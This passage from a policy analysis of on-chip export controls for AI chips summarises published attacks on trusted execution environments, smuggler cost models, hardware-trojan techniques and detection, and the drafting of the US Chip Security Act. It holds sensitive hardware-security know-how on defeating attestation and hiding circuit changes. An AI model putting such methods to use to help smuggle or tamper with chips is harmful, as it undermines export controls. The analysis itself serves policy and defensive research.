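The vendors openly state the limits of these guarantees. Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host computer, reads the traffic to the GPU, installs different firmware or pulls the GPU out of the server. It excludes anyone who opens the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Nvidia also does not promise that the machine will keep running, because whoever controls the host can always stop it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on their processors' memory.

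These exclusions are reasonable for their intended market, where customers rent machines from a company that guards them and has a reputation to protect. Intel advises customers to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. A regulator has no such physical protection for chips that a smuggler holds.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the memory of server processors. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard. The study by Gu and colleagues, first released in July 2025, and the University of Toronto's GPUBreach examined Nvidia's GPUs and needed no extra hardware.

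| Work | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard; a device costing less than €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Physical attacks are out of scope; a setting on newer Intel processors helps |
| WireTap | Physical access; an interposer costing up to about $1,000 | A way to recover secrets that SGX protects, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
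| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system; less than $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside AMD's TEE | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Study of Nvidia's confidential computing | Control of the host's software | Details of commands sent to the GPU, and possibly some power to reorder or drop them | The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia |
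| GPUBreach | Permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU | Access to all of the GPU's memory, then control of the host | Nvidia said it might update a security notice |

The memory attacks are cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment and think a hobbyist could do the same.

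WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier SGX for client computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler form of encryption, which produces the same scrambled text whenever the processor writes the same data to the same place in memory. Someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the encryption key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change this in existing processors.

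The TEE.fail attack works on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and its Xeon 6 line, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only on an older type of memory. AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes and requires compromising the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement would be a serious obstacle for a cloud company's cleaner, but not for the chip's owner, who installed the operating system.

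The same article describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers, but this is less accurate for Nvidia. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign false reports about the host computer, then presented the genuine attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from a GPU. The method let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without TEE protection. A regulator who trusted such a report could be shown the attestation of a compliant chip in one building while the real work ran in another.

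Some attacks require no physical tampering. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports from this secret. Signature checks, which offline licences depend on, can also fail. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in the way AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. The flaw allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode.

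The results for Nvidia's GPUs are less serious. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU encrypts the contents of commands from the host but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. Someone who controlled the host might alter that information to reorder, repeat or omit commands. The team obtained no keys. It could not assess one of the six data paths it identified, because Nvidia keeps the software closed.

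The attack in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks more alarming but affects fewer of the relevant chips. It uses Rowhammer, in which rapidly repeated access to one row of memory cells changes the data in neighbouring rows. Lin, Yan and colleagues used it to steal cryptographic keys from another program, cut some AI models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero, and take over the host computer.

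The Rowhammer attack targeted an RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and some cloud servers, with its memory's error correction switched off. Two cloud providers that the researchers checked supplied such cards that way by default. Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the high-bandwidth memory in server GPUs such as the H100, although Nvidia suggests in a notice that several generations, including the H100's, may be affected. The attack is mainly a danger to owners, since it gives a program powers that the owner already has, but it would help an owner attack a control that kept its code in the GPU's main memory. The H100's System Processor loads its main firmware there, so designers should probably put a licence check somewhere else.

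Interposers are also harder to use on an AI chip than on a server processor. Server memory comes in modules that anyone can unplug, but the H100's memory is inside the chip's package. Gu and colleagues say opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. None of these teams extracted the identity key of a data-centre GPU. Their work is therefore strong evidence against a control that relies on the host processor's attestation, but weaker evidence against one that is entirely inside the GPU.

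### The "Six Layers" assessment

In July 2025, before that autumn's memory attacks, Baker and colleagues judged in a paper on six layers of verification that on-chip mechanisms "will likely have irreparable design flaws" unless someone makes a major effort. They expect complex or frequently changing mechanisms to do worst.

Their case rests partly on the industry's record. According to Intel, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for finding bugs.

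They also think the problem is partly inherent in using one chip both to do the work and to police it. Chipmakers compete on speed and release dates, and better security can make chips slower and delay their release. Replacing chips that have hardware flaws would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

The paper may be too harsh in saying that Nvidia's chips lack a region devoted solely to security and rely on the more general System Processor. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia designed SEC2, the H100 processor that guards the identity key, specifically for confidential computing.

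Baker and colleagues also qualify their judgement, allowing that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough and that the necessary effort might be feasible over a longer period. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed. It requires a mechanism to work against a state determined to hide what it is doing, and a control that fails this very strict standard could still stop most smugglers.

They would still use on-chip features as one layer among six, and they put much of their hope in methods that watch the chip from outside:

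- **Network taps** would record samples of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare them with the work the owner had declared.
- **Analogue sensors** would measure things such as power use. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers, then check whether that work accounted for all the computing the sensors implied.
- **People** would provide the remaining three layers, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

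A separate device can be simpler than an AI chip, and engineers can design it for security from the start. But it would sit in the owner's building, so it would need a sealed enclosure and random inspections. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

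These methods mainly suit a treaty under which states declare their large data centres. They are less useful against a smuggler who declares nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden collections of chips by tracing random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their lives.

### One chip or ten thousand

Supporters of on-chip controls reply that a successful attack in a laboratory may not matter much, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would edit or probe that many one by one. Petrie designed his redundant security blocks to make each chip harder to attack.

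The reply holds only if the attacker must start again with each chip. This was not true of Secret, a blockchain network that was supposed to keep its users' contracts confidential and whose currency had a market value of $57 million. Every computer that ran the network held the same master key inside a TEE. Chuang and colleagues attacked one computer and obtained the master key, and with it the confidential data of the whole network.

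Giving each chip its own key is safer, but it is not enough if the verifier doesn't check which chip a key belongs to. Chuang and colleagues were able to use an Intel key from one machine to sign false reports for any other. A regulator could limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and accepting each key as proof of only one of them. A smuggler who used one stolen key for a thousand chips could then account for only one.

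After the researchers disclosed TEE.fail to them, several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs took a similar approach. They began to accept only processors they knew were in secure places, or to check that a machine was in a reputable cloud. This is awkward for supporters of location checks on AI chips, because an export-control official would rely on attestation to find out where a machine is, while these projects want to know where it is before they trust its attestation.

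Whether a secret is unique to one chip also matters less than how much it costs to repeat the attack. An owner with a software method like the one for AMD's Milan might run it on a thousand machines for little more than the cost of running it on one. For an offline licence, the possibilities are:

| What the attacker has | What it unlocks | How the authorities could respond |
|---|---|---|
| A physical method that disables the check on one chip | That chip | Try to make the work slower or more destructive in the next generation |
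| A software flaw in the check | Every chip with that firmware | Issue an update, which a smuggler will not install |
| The licensor's signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | Replace the key, if the chips allow it and their owners cooperate |

### What a smuggler could afford

The economics can be worked out roughly. Suppose a smuggler buys H100s at the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues use and can resell an unlocked one for $45,000. The $15,000 markup is an assumption, and so are the costs of the attacks. Some chips will not survive the work, and a ruined chip is worth nothing. If *N* is the number of chips, *s* the share that survive, *c* the cost of the work on each chip and *F* the cost of developing or buying the method, the profit is

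*N* × (45,000*s* − 30,000 − *c*) − *F*.

| Attack | *F* | *c* | *s* | Result for 100 chips | Result for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on each chip | $2 million | $5,000 | 90% | $1.5 million loss | $53 million profit |
| The same work on a chip that often destroys itself | $2 million | $5,000 | 70% | $2.4 million loss | $37 million loss |
| Stolen licensing key | $50 million | $10 | 100% | $48.5 million loss | $99.9 million profit |

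A small smuggler would lose money in all three cases. At 10,000 chips, physical work is profitable if 90% of the chips survive but loses a lot of money if only 70% do. At these prices, the smuggler breaks even when about 78% survive. Each additional ten percentage points of ruined chips costs $4,500 per chip, almost as much as doubling the labour. Designers may therefore gain a lot from a mechanism that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, provided it does not also destroy honest owners' chips.

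The work would also take a large smuggler a long time. A laboratory that could process 20 chips a day would need 500 working days, or about two years, to process 10,000, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. A smuggler with a stolen key might do the same job in an afternoon.

The calculation would be much worse for regulators if someone found an attack on GPUs as cheap as TEE.fail. Even if a smuggler bought a new $1,000 set of equipment for every eight-GPU server, the equipment would add only $125 to the cost of each chip.

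A state may not care about resale profits. Petrie's benchmark, a secret project with $1 billion trying to unlock 10,000 chips, could spend $100,000 on each chip, more than three times its purchase price. Such a project could easily afford to break a control that is too expensive for smugglers to break.

### Evidence of tampering

For states, Ansari recommends a different standard. A state could break the controls on its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material.

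The interposer attacks show that evidence of tampering may have to come from outside the chip. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Inspectors would need a seal on the server's case, or a camera pointed at it, to know that anyone had opened it.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every machine. If an owner has tampered with 100 chips out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering. This works only at sites that let inspectors in, which a smuggler would not do, but smuggled chips would be missing from the site the buyer declared. The regulator could then stop renewing their licences, but this would not affect chips whose licence check the smuggler had already disabled.

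O'Gara and colleagues recommend layers of protection and regular audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's requirements for security products. But certification can make people overconfident. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

### Do newer chips close the gaps?

Manufacturers do fix some weaknesses. Baker and colleagues cite Apple's iPhone, which was easy to break into in the early 2010s, as a product whose security record has improved a great deal. Intel says an optional integrity check on its fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

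Nvidia has made progress too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that the company's B200 encrypts traffic between GPUs as well as traffic to the host. In their tests of well-configured systems, confidential computing slowed running language models by about 1–3%. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, which matters more here because many of the proposed rules concern training. Both work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the security was sound.

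A fix for one attack often leaves another open. BadRAM, a 2024 attack, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which got past the fixes. AMD's latest server processors hide encrypted memory from software on the host to stop an earlier kind of attack, but TEE.fail read the encrypted memory from the memory connection instead.

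Ordinary customers can tolerate this cycle of attacks and fixes because each new generation of chips is harder to attack than the last. An export control, however, has to work for as long as a chip is worth smuggling. If researchers break a chip in its second year, a smuggler who already has one can use their method for the rest of the chip's life.

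## Whether anyone can check what a chip contains

The attacks in the last section all began with a chip that had left the factory as designed, but buyers and regulators may doubt that a given chip did. A buyer may fear that it contains something undeclared, such as a kill switch, which is roughly what China's internet regulator suggested about the H20. A regulator may fear that someone weakened the declared control during design or manufacture, so that the chip passes its tests but will run without a licence. Both fears concern hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip's circuit.

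The regulator's search is easier than the buyer's because the regulator can concentrate on the control and the circuits connected to it. The buyer has to search the whole chip, since an unannounced circuit could be anywhere among an H100's 80 billion transistors.

### From source design to finished chip

A chip goes through many hands before it reaches a customer. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, describe a typical route, which can be simplified to five steps:

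1. Engineers write a source design in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. They often include blocks from other companies.
2. Software converts this into a list of logic gates and connections. It builds them from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits such as a single gate.
3. The designer or a contractor decides where each cell and wire will go. The result is the layout, a file that specifies every shape on every layer of the chip.
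4. A manufacturer such as TSMC turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit on silicon wafers.
5. The finished chips go through packaging and testing, then to the customer.

During the first three steps, a rogue engineer or a supplier could add a trojan that becomes part of the official layout. After that, an attacker has to change the layout file, the masks or the manufacturing process. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one employee with access to the files, or a hacker who broke into the system through which customers submit them, could swap a few cells, and the rest of the factory would unknowingly make the altered chips in ordinary production.

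Inspectors who compare a chip with its layout can find only changes made after the layout was finished, because a trojan already in the layout will appear in both.

### What researchers have managed to hide

In 2013, researchers proposed a trojan that adds no gates or wires. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can hold a signal permanently at 0 or 1 while the wiring still looks correct. The researchers tried this on a circuit derived from Intel's random-number generator. A similar change could weaken an offline licence. If the chip's "random" requests started to repeat, its owner could reuse old licences.

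Yang and colleagues took a different approach with A2 and had a working chip made. They added a circuit to empty space in the layout of a simple processor. The smallest version of the circuit needs only one extra gate. Each time a particular wire switches between 0 and 1, the circuit stores a little charge, which slowly leaks away. Normal programs rarely switch the wire often enough for the charge to build up. A program written to trigger the circuit switches the wire rapidly until the charge crosses a threshold. The circuit then changes the bit that records whether the program has administrator powers.

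The two designs are hard to find for different reasons. Yang and colleagues note that a dopant trojan is difficult to see, but ordinary tests are more likely to reveal it because it is limited to existing circuits and cannot easily wait for a complicated trigger. A2 can wait for a trigger that testers are very unlikely to produce by chance, but it adds components that a microscope could find.

A trojan could also corrupt an AI chip's results without stopping the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that slightly alters an image-recognition model so that a few of its internal values become unusually high when a chosen mark appears in a picture. A hidden circuit detects those values and changes the answer. The circuit can add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. *HAMLOCK* calls the circuit undetectable but does not test any hardware detection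 methods, and it covers custom accelerators for small devices, not GPUs. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in AI accelerators.

### Comparing chips with their layouts

The best public test of detection used four chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean finer circuits). Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium had both the chips and their layouts. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one of them made small changes to the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The others, who did not know what had changed or where, stripped the chips down, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to check more than 1.5 million standard cells for mismatches with the layouts.

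They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. They also had about 500 false alarms, or one for every 3,000 cells. Dust was a serious problem because a single speck could hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images to find out why the smallest chip was the hardest. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots in each cell. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another:

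| Process | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the 2026 method | Pairs of different cells with identical vias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The new method found all 24 swaps, but the last column shows that the 2023 test was too easy. Most of the identical-looking pairs have opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns a 1 into a 0. A clever attacker would choose these pairs, and sharper images of the same layer would not help much because the cells have the same pattern there.

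Dorschel and colleagues showed that such an attacker could make a small processor's check for administrator powers always succeed with two swaps between inverters and buffers in its 28-nanometre layout. They did not manufacture the altered chip. A licence check also ends in a yes or a no, so a similar swap might make it accept anything. A regulator could catch this by giving the chip a forged licence. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger would pass this test, but it would need more altered cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

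Designers can prevent these invisible swaps by avoiding cells that look identical to another cell. On the 28-nanometre processor, this increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. Regulators therefore have good reason to specify which cells a control may use. But avoiding those cells would not stop a wholly dishonest factory, which could change the dopants or redraw the cells.

Dopant changes are visible with enough effort. For *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made a test chip and could distinguish all four combinations of dopants in electron-microscope images. They had to photograph the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

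AI chips have much smaller features than any chip in these tests. Petrie says they are made with processes below 7 nanometres, and no one seems to have published a comparison of a chip at 5 nanometres or below with its layout. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike at smaller sizes, though they extrapolated from only one 28-nanometre library.

The number of cells is also a problem. At four transistors per gate, an H100 would have about 20 billion gates. At one false alarm per 3,000 gates, someone would have to check nearly 7 million false alarms on every chip. This figure is rough, partly because much of a GPU is memory, which is very regular. One of Petrie's security blocks, with about 10,000 gates, would produce three or four false alarms. A regulator who wants to examine the control might therefore manage an inspection that is hopeless for a buyer who wants to rule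 out hidden circuits.

### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so it can only check chips that won't be used. X-rays and infrared light can image a chip without destroying it, but so far they show either very fine detail in a tiny region or coarse detail across the whole chip.

The most detailed X-ray images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that fill a large building and produce extremely bright X-rays. A team at the Swiss Light Source imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Fattaruso reported in *Physics Today* in 2024 that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

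The team recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second. At that rate, imaging a cube roughly 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) on each side takes 40 hours. An H100 has an area of about 800 square millimetres, so imaging a layer 5 microns deep across the whole chip would take around 140,000 years, or 3,500 years after the upgrade. Imaging a single security block would take less than a month, or about 16 hours after the upgrade.

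Synchrotron imaging may also require some damage to the chip. *BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The team first had to thin the chip from the back. The final image was made up of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide.

Laboratory X-ray machines are more convenient but much less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) reports a system that can image features of 160 nanometres. Commercial machines typically resolve features of 300 nanometres to 1 micron, and the paper finds that the chip industry has no very good way to do fast, non-destructive imaging in-house below 500 nanometres.

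In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Andrew "bunnie" Huang proposed a far cheaper method. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified consumer camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while the chip is still on its circuit board. An exposure takes a few seconds. A professional tool for similar work costs about $1 million.

Each pixel in his images covers 1.1 to 1.9 microns, while a typical gate in a 28-nanometre chip is only 0.8 microns tall, so the method can reveal an extra block of memory but not a swapped gate. He proposes combining the images with a self-test that is hard to fake, so that a trojan able to fake the result would need enough extra circuitry to be visible in the images. No one has yet demonstrated this on an AI chip, and he expects it to be better suited to checking small security chips than to checking every chip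 in a system.

| Method | Detail | Time or cost | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Individual cells at 28 nm | Several thousand images for four small chips | Destroys it |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm | 40 hours for a tiny region, perhaps 1 hour after the upgrade | May require thinning |
| Laboratory X-rays | 160 nm features | Faster and more accessible than a synchrotron | Leaves it intact in principle |
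| Infrared camera | 1.1–1.9 microns per pixel | Seconds, with a modified consumer camera | Leaves it working and in place |

Unlike higher-resolution methods, infrared inspection lets buyers check the chip they will use without destroying it or sending it away. Andrew Huang points out that a buyer who destroys a sample learns only about that sample, not the chip in the server. A buyer who sends the actual chip to a synchrotron has to trust everyone who handles it on the way back.

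### What a sample of 300 chips can show

Petrie's remedy for tampering in the supply chain is to audit the final design, then take apart and image a random sample of the manufactured chips. Suppose that 1% of a very large batch has been altered and that imaging always reveals the change. Each chip in the sample has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors would therefore find at least one altered chip with a probability of

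1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. The cost rises quickly if fewer chips are altered:

| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 chips include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | $90 million |
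| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 | $900 million |

Sampling suits the regulator's problem fairly well. If a corrupt factory weakened the controls on 10,000 chips out of a million, enough for the secret project that Petrie has in mind, inspecting 300 chips at random would probably reveal the tampering. Changes to the masks for the whole production run would be even easier to detect, because they would affect every chip and inspectors would need to open only one.

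Sampling does much less for a buyer who fears espionage, since a spy may need only one altered chip in the right ministry. If a batch of 10,000 contains one such chip, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Someone could also swap in an altered chip after the sampling, while the batch is on its way to the customer. Buyers can make this harder by choosing the sample themselves from chips that have already arrived, but they would still probably miss a single altered chip.

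The calculation also depends on the imaging. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%, which a larger sample can make up for. But if they miss the change because two cells look identical, they will miss it in every chip, however many they sample.

Sampling also doesn't help with a flaw in the reference design. If the source design contains a trojan or an honest mistake, every chip will match its layout, and even destructive inspection of the entire batch would find no difference. The start-up flaw in Intel's Management Engine was of this kind, because the chips were accurate copies of a faulty design.

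### Making the control easier to check

Someone therefore has to check the design itself. The simplest step is to publish the control's source design, as the open-source root-of-trust projects do. Inspectors would also need the layout to know what the circuit should look like, but the layout may be harder to publish because it contains the manufacturer's standard cells, which are usually confidential.

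Formal verification can go further than reading the design. Engineers state a rule, such as "the chip never does licensed work when its allowance is zero", and use software to prove mathematically that the design obeys it in every possible state. This is more realistic for a small licence checker than for a whole GPU. Engineers can also prove that the list of gates in step 2 does the same thing as the source design.

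A proof covers only the rules that someone thought to state, so a circuit could obey the licence rule and still leak data. The proof also applies to a logical description of the chip, not to the silicon. Yang and colleagues note that checks on the source design would miss A2, which works through stored charge and is inserted after those checks are finished. A control that rival states relied on would therefore need both verification of the design and imaging of the manufactured chip.

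Another option is to move the control onto a separate, simple chip. FlexHEG's guarantee processor already sits beside the AI chip, so the two would not have to use the same manufacturing process. If engineers made the control chip at 40 or 90 nanometres and avoided the lookalike cells, inspectors could use methods that, in tests, found every change at those sizes. More countries could also manufacture it. However, a chip made with an older process would be slower. It could easily check a licence but might struggle to encrypt all the data passing in and out of a modern GPU, as the guarantee processor is meant to do.

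A separate control chip would also let two rivals inspect the control chip without seeing the GPU's design. The US is unlikely to give China the full layout of a GPU that it will not sell there, and Nvidia would not want competitors to see that layout. A control chip with a published design contains no such secrets. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for these parts secured and monitored to the satisfaction of everyone who relies on them, but do not specify how this would work.

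Each state could post observers at the factory and packaging plant. When a batch was finished, both states would pick chips at random and take them to their own laboratories. The rest would travel under both states' seals until they were installed. Neither state would have to trust the other's microscopes, but they would need a way to settle a dispute if only one state's laboratory reported a trojan. They could exchange images and then open more chips in front of both teams.

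Tamper protection, however, obstructs honest inspectors as well as smugglers. FlexHEG's enclosure would erase the chip's secrets if someone opened it, and Petrie suggests putting some security blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as inside a stack of memory chips. The two states would therefore have to finish most of their checks before anyone sealed the enclosures.

### What each side could know, and for how long

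If all this worked, the regulator would have good evidence that the control chips matched a verified design and that nobody had weakened a large share of them. It would still have to check that the GPU could not bypass the control chip. That depends on Nvidia's closed design or on an enclosure that forces all traffic through the control chip.

The buyer would know that the declared control worked as described in its published design, but would know little more than before about the GPU, which could still contain an unannounced kill switch. If the guarantee processor encrypted everything that left the enclosure, it would be harder for a hidden circuit to send out readable data, but the circuit could still stop the chip.

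A rival state with its own laboratory would have better microscopes than the buyer, but it also could not learn from images of destroyed chips whether the factory had kept copies of the secret keys it put into the other chips.

Even this knowledge may not last, because a firmware update can change what a chip does without changing its circuits. The guarantee processor is general-purpose, so inspecting its circuits reveals very little about the rules it will enforce. Two states could spend a year inspecting the hardware and reading the first version of the firmware, then receive a new version three months later. The buyer has the same problem with the GPU, since Nvidia could add a kill switch to its own firmware and examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal it.

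Attestation helps a little, because the parties can compare the firmware a chip reports with a version they have reviewed. But they would have to review every update before its installation deadline, and trust the keys used to sign the report.

Designers could instead wire into the circuit a rule for accepting updates, such as requiring signatures from both states. Inspectors could then look for that rule, and for the public keys, in the chips they destroyed. But a key wired into a circuit is a string of ones and zeros, and in the 40-nanometre library that Dorschel and colleagues studied, the cells that supply a constant one and a constant zero looked identical. Designers would therefore have to store the key in a form that a microscope can read.

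With such a rule, neither state could change the firmware alone, but either could block an urgent security fix.

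## Whether a limited mandate would stay limited

The law behind a chip control can change after the chips are in use, just as their firmware can. A buyer might accept a location check but still worry that stricter controls would follow. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules under the Chip Security Act, could require a licence check or a kill switch. Careful wording in the act can restrain the department, but it cannot stop a later Congress from passing a stricter law.

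### How the bill changed

The U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act*, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025 with Foster and six others, went further than any later version. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips and ordered a study of stronger mechanisms within a year. The study had to cover "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That wording would cover slowing a chip or shutting it down.

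The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law was wrong to treat the study as a kill-switch mandate, but it had some reason to worry, because if the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary would have had to require them within two years. The stronger mechanisms could also serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate, which is a very broad purpose for an anti-smuggling law.

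Two months later, a replacement text dated 15 July was circulating in the House. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) appears to remove both workload verification and the study of modifying chips. It lets exporters use audits or company certifications instead of pings and adds a clause about kill switches. That August, Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the act to the previous year's defence bill, but it did not become law.

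The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes several passages that had changed since the first bill. Huizenga revised the text again in June so that the House could add it to this year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

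| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, following a study of the options |
| What satisfies it | Location verification | Audits, pings or other mechanisms | Audits, company attestations, pings or other mechanisms |
| Rule that companies report suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the Secretary |
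| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If the Secretary finds one appropriate | Must require it | May require it | May require it |

Over 13 months, the drafters removed the most intrusive studies, gave companies more ways to comply and made several duties optional. This is good evidence that industry and cautious legislators can narrow such a bill while it is in Congress, but weaker evidence about what a regulator would do with its remaining powers.

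Some of the Secretary's powers also grew. Every version lets the Secretary keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. The first bill let the Secretary demand this information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment lets the Secretary demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) found that the committee's version already covered companies that need no export licence, although the Office expected those companies to have the information readily available.

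The Secretary also has some control over the act's geographical reach. The act is meant to detect diversion to "destinations of concern", which are countries under a US arms embargo and any other country the Secretary chooses. The required mechanisms may vary by region and by company, so the Secretary could impose a stricter one on buyers in a single country.

The exemption for chips inside the US is less of a concession than it seems, because the first bill already applied only to chips exported or transferred abroad. The June amendment makes that limit explicit. If a manufacturer put the same firmware in all its chips to save money, American customers would still get the mechanism, though no rule would require them to use it.

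Huizenga's amendment was one of two routes into law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stuck after a vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to keep the act in the final package. Eastland's sources said that it had "minimal changes" and that Congress might release the package within days. Until then, the June amendment is only a guide to the final text, and the negotiators may have preferred the Senate's wording.

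### Is the kill-switch clause a ban?

The June amendment contains a rule of construction, a clause about how to interpret the rest of a law. Under it, nothing in the act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. The clause gives two examples, a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It doesn't mention offline licensing, but that is clearly the same kind of mechanism.

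The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this clause in reply to people who say the bill mandates a kill switch. The Fund is right that the bill does not mandate one. But while the clause leaves the Secretary free not to require a kill switch, it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one.

The clause prevents anyone from reading the act's main requirement, which the Secretary has to impose, as a demand for a kill switch. Without the clause, someone could argue that a chip is not properly "secured" against diversion unless the government can turn it off.

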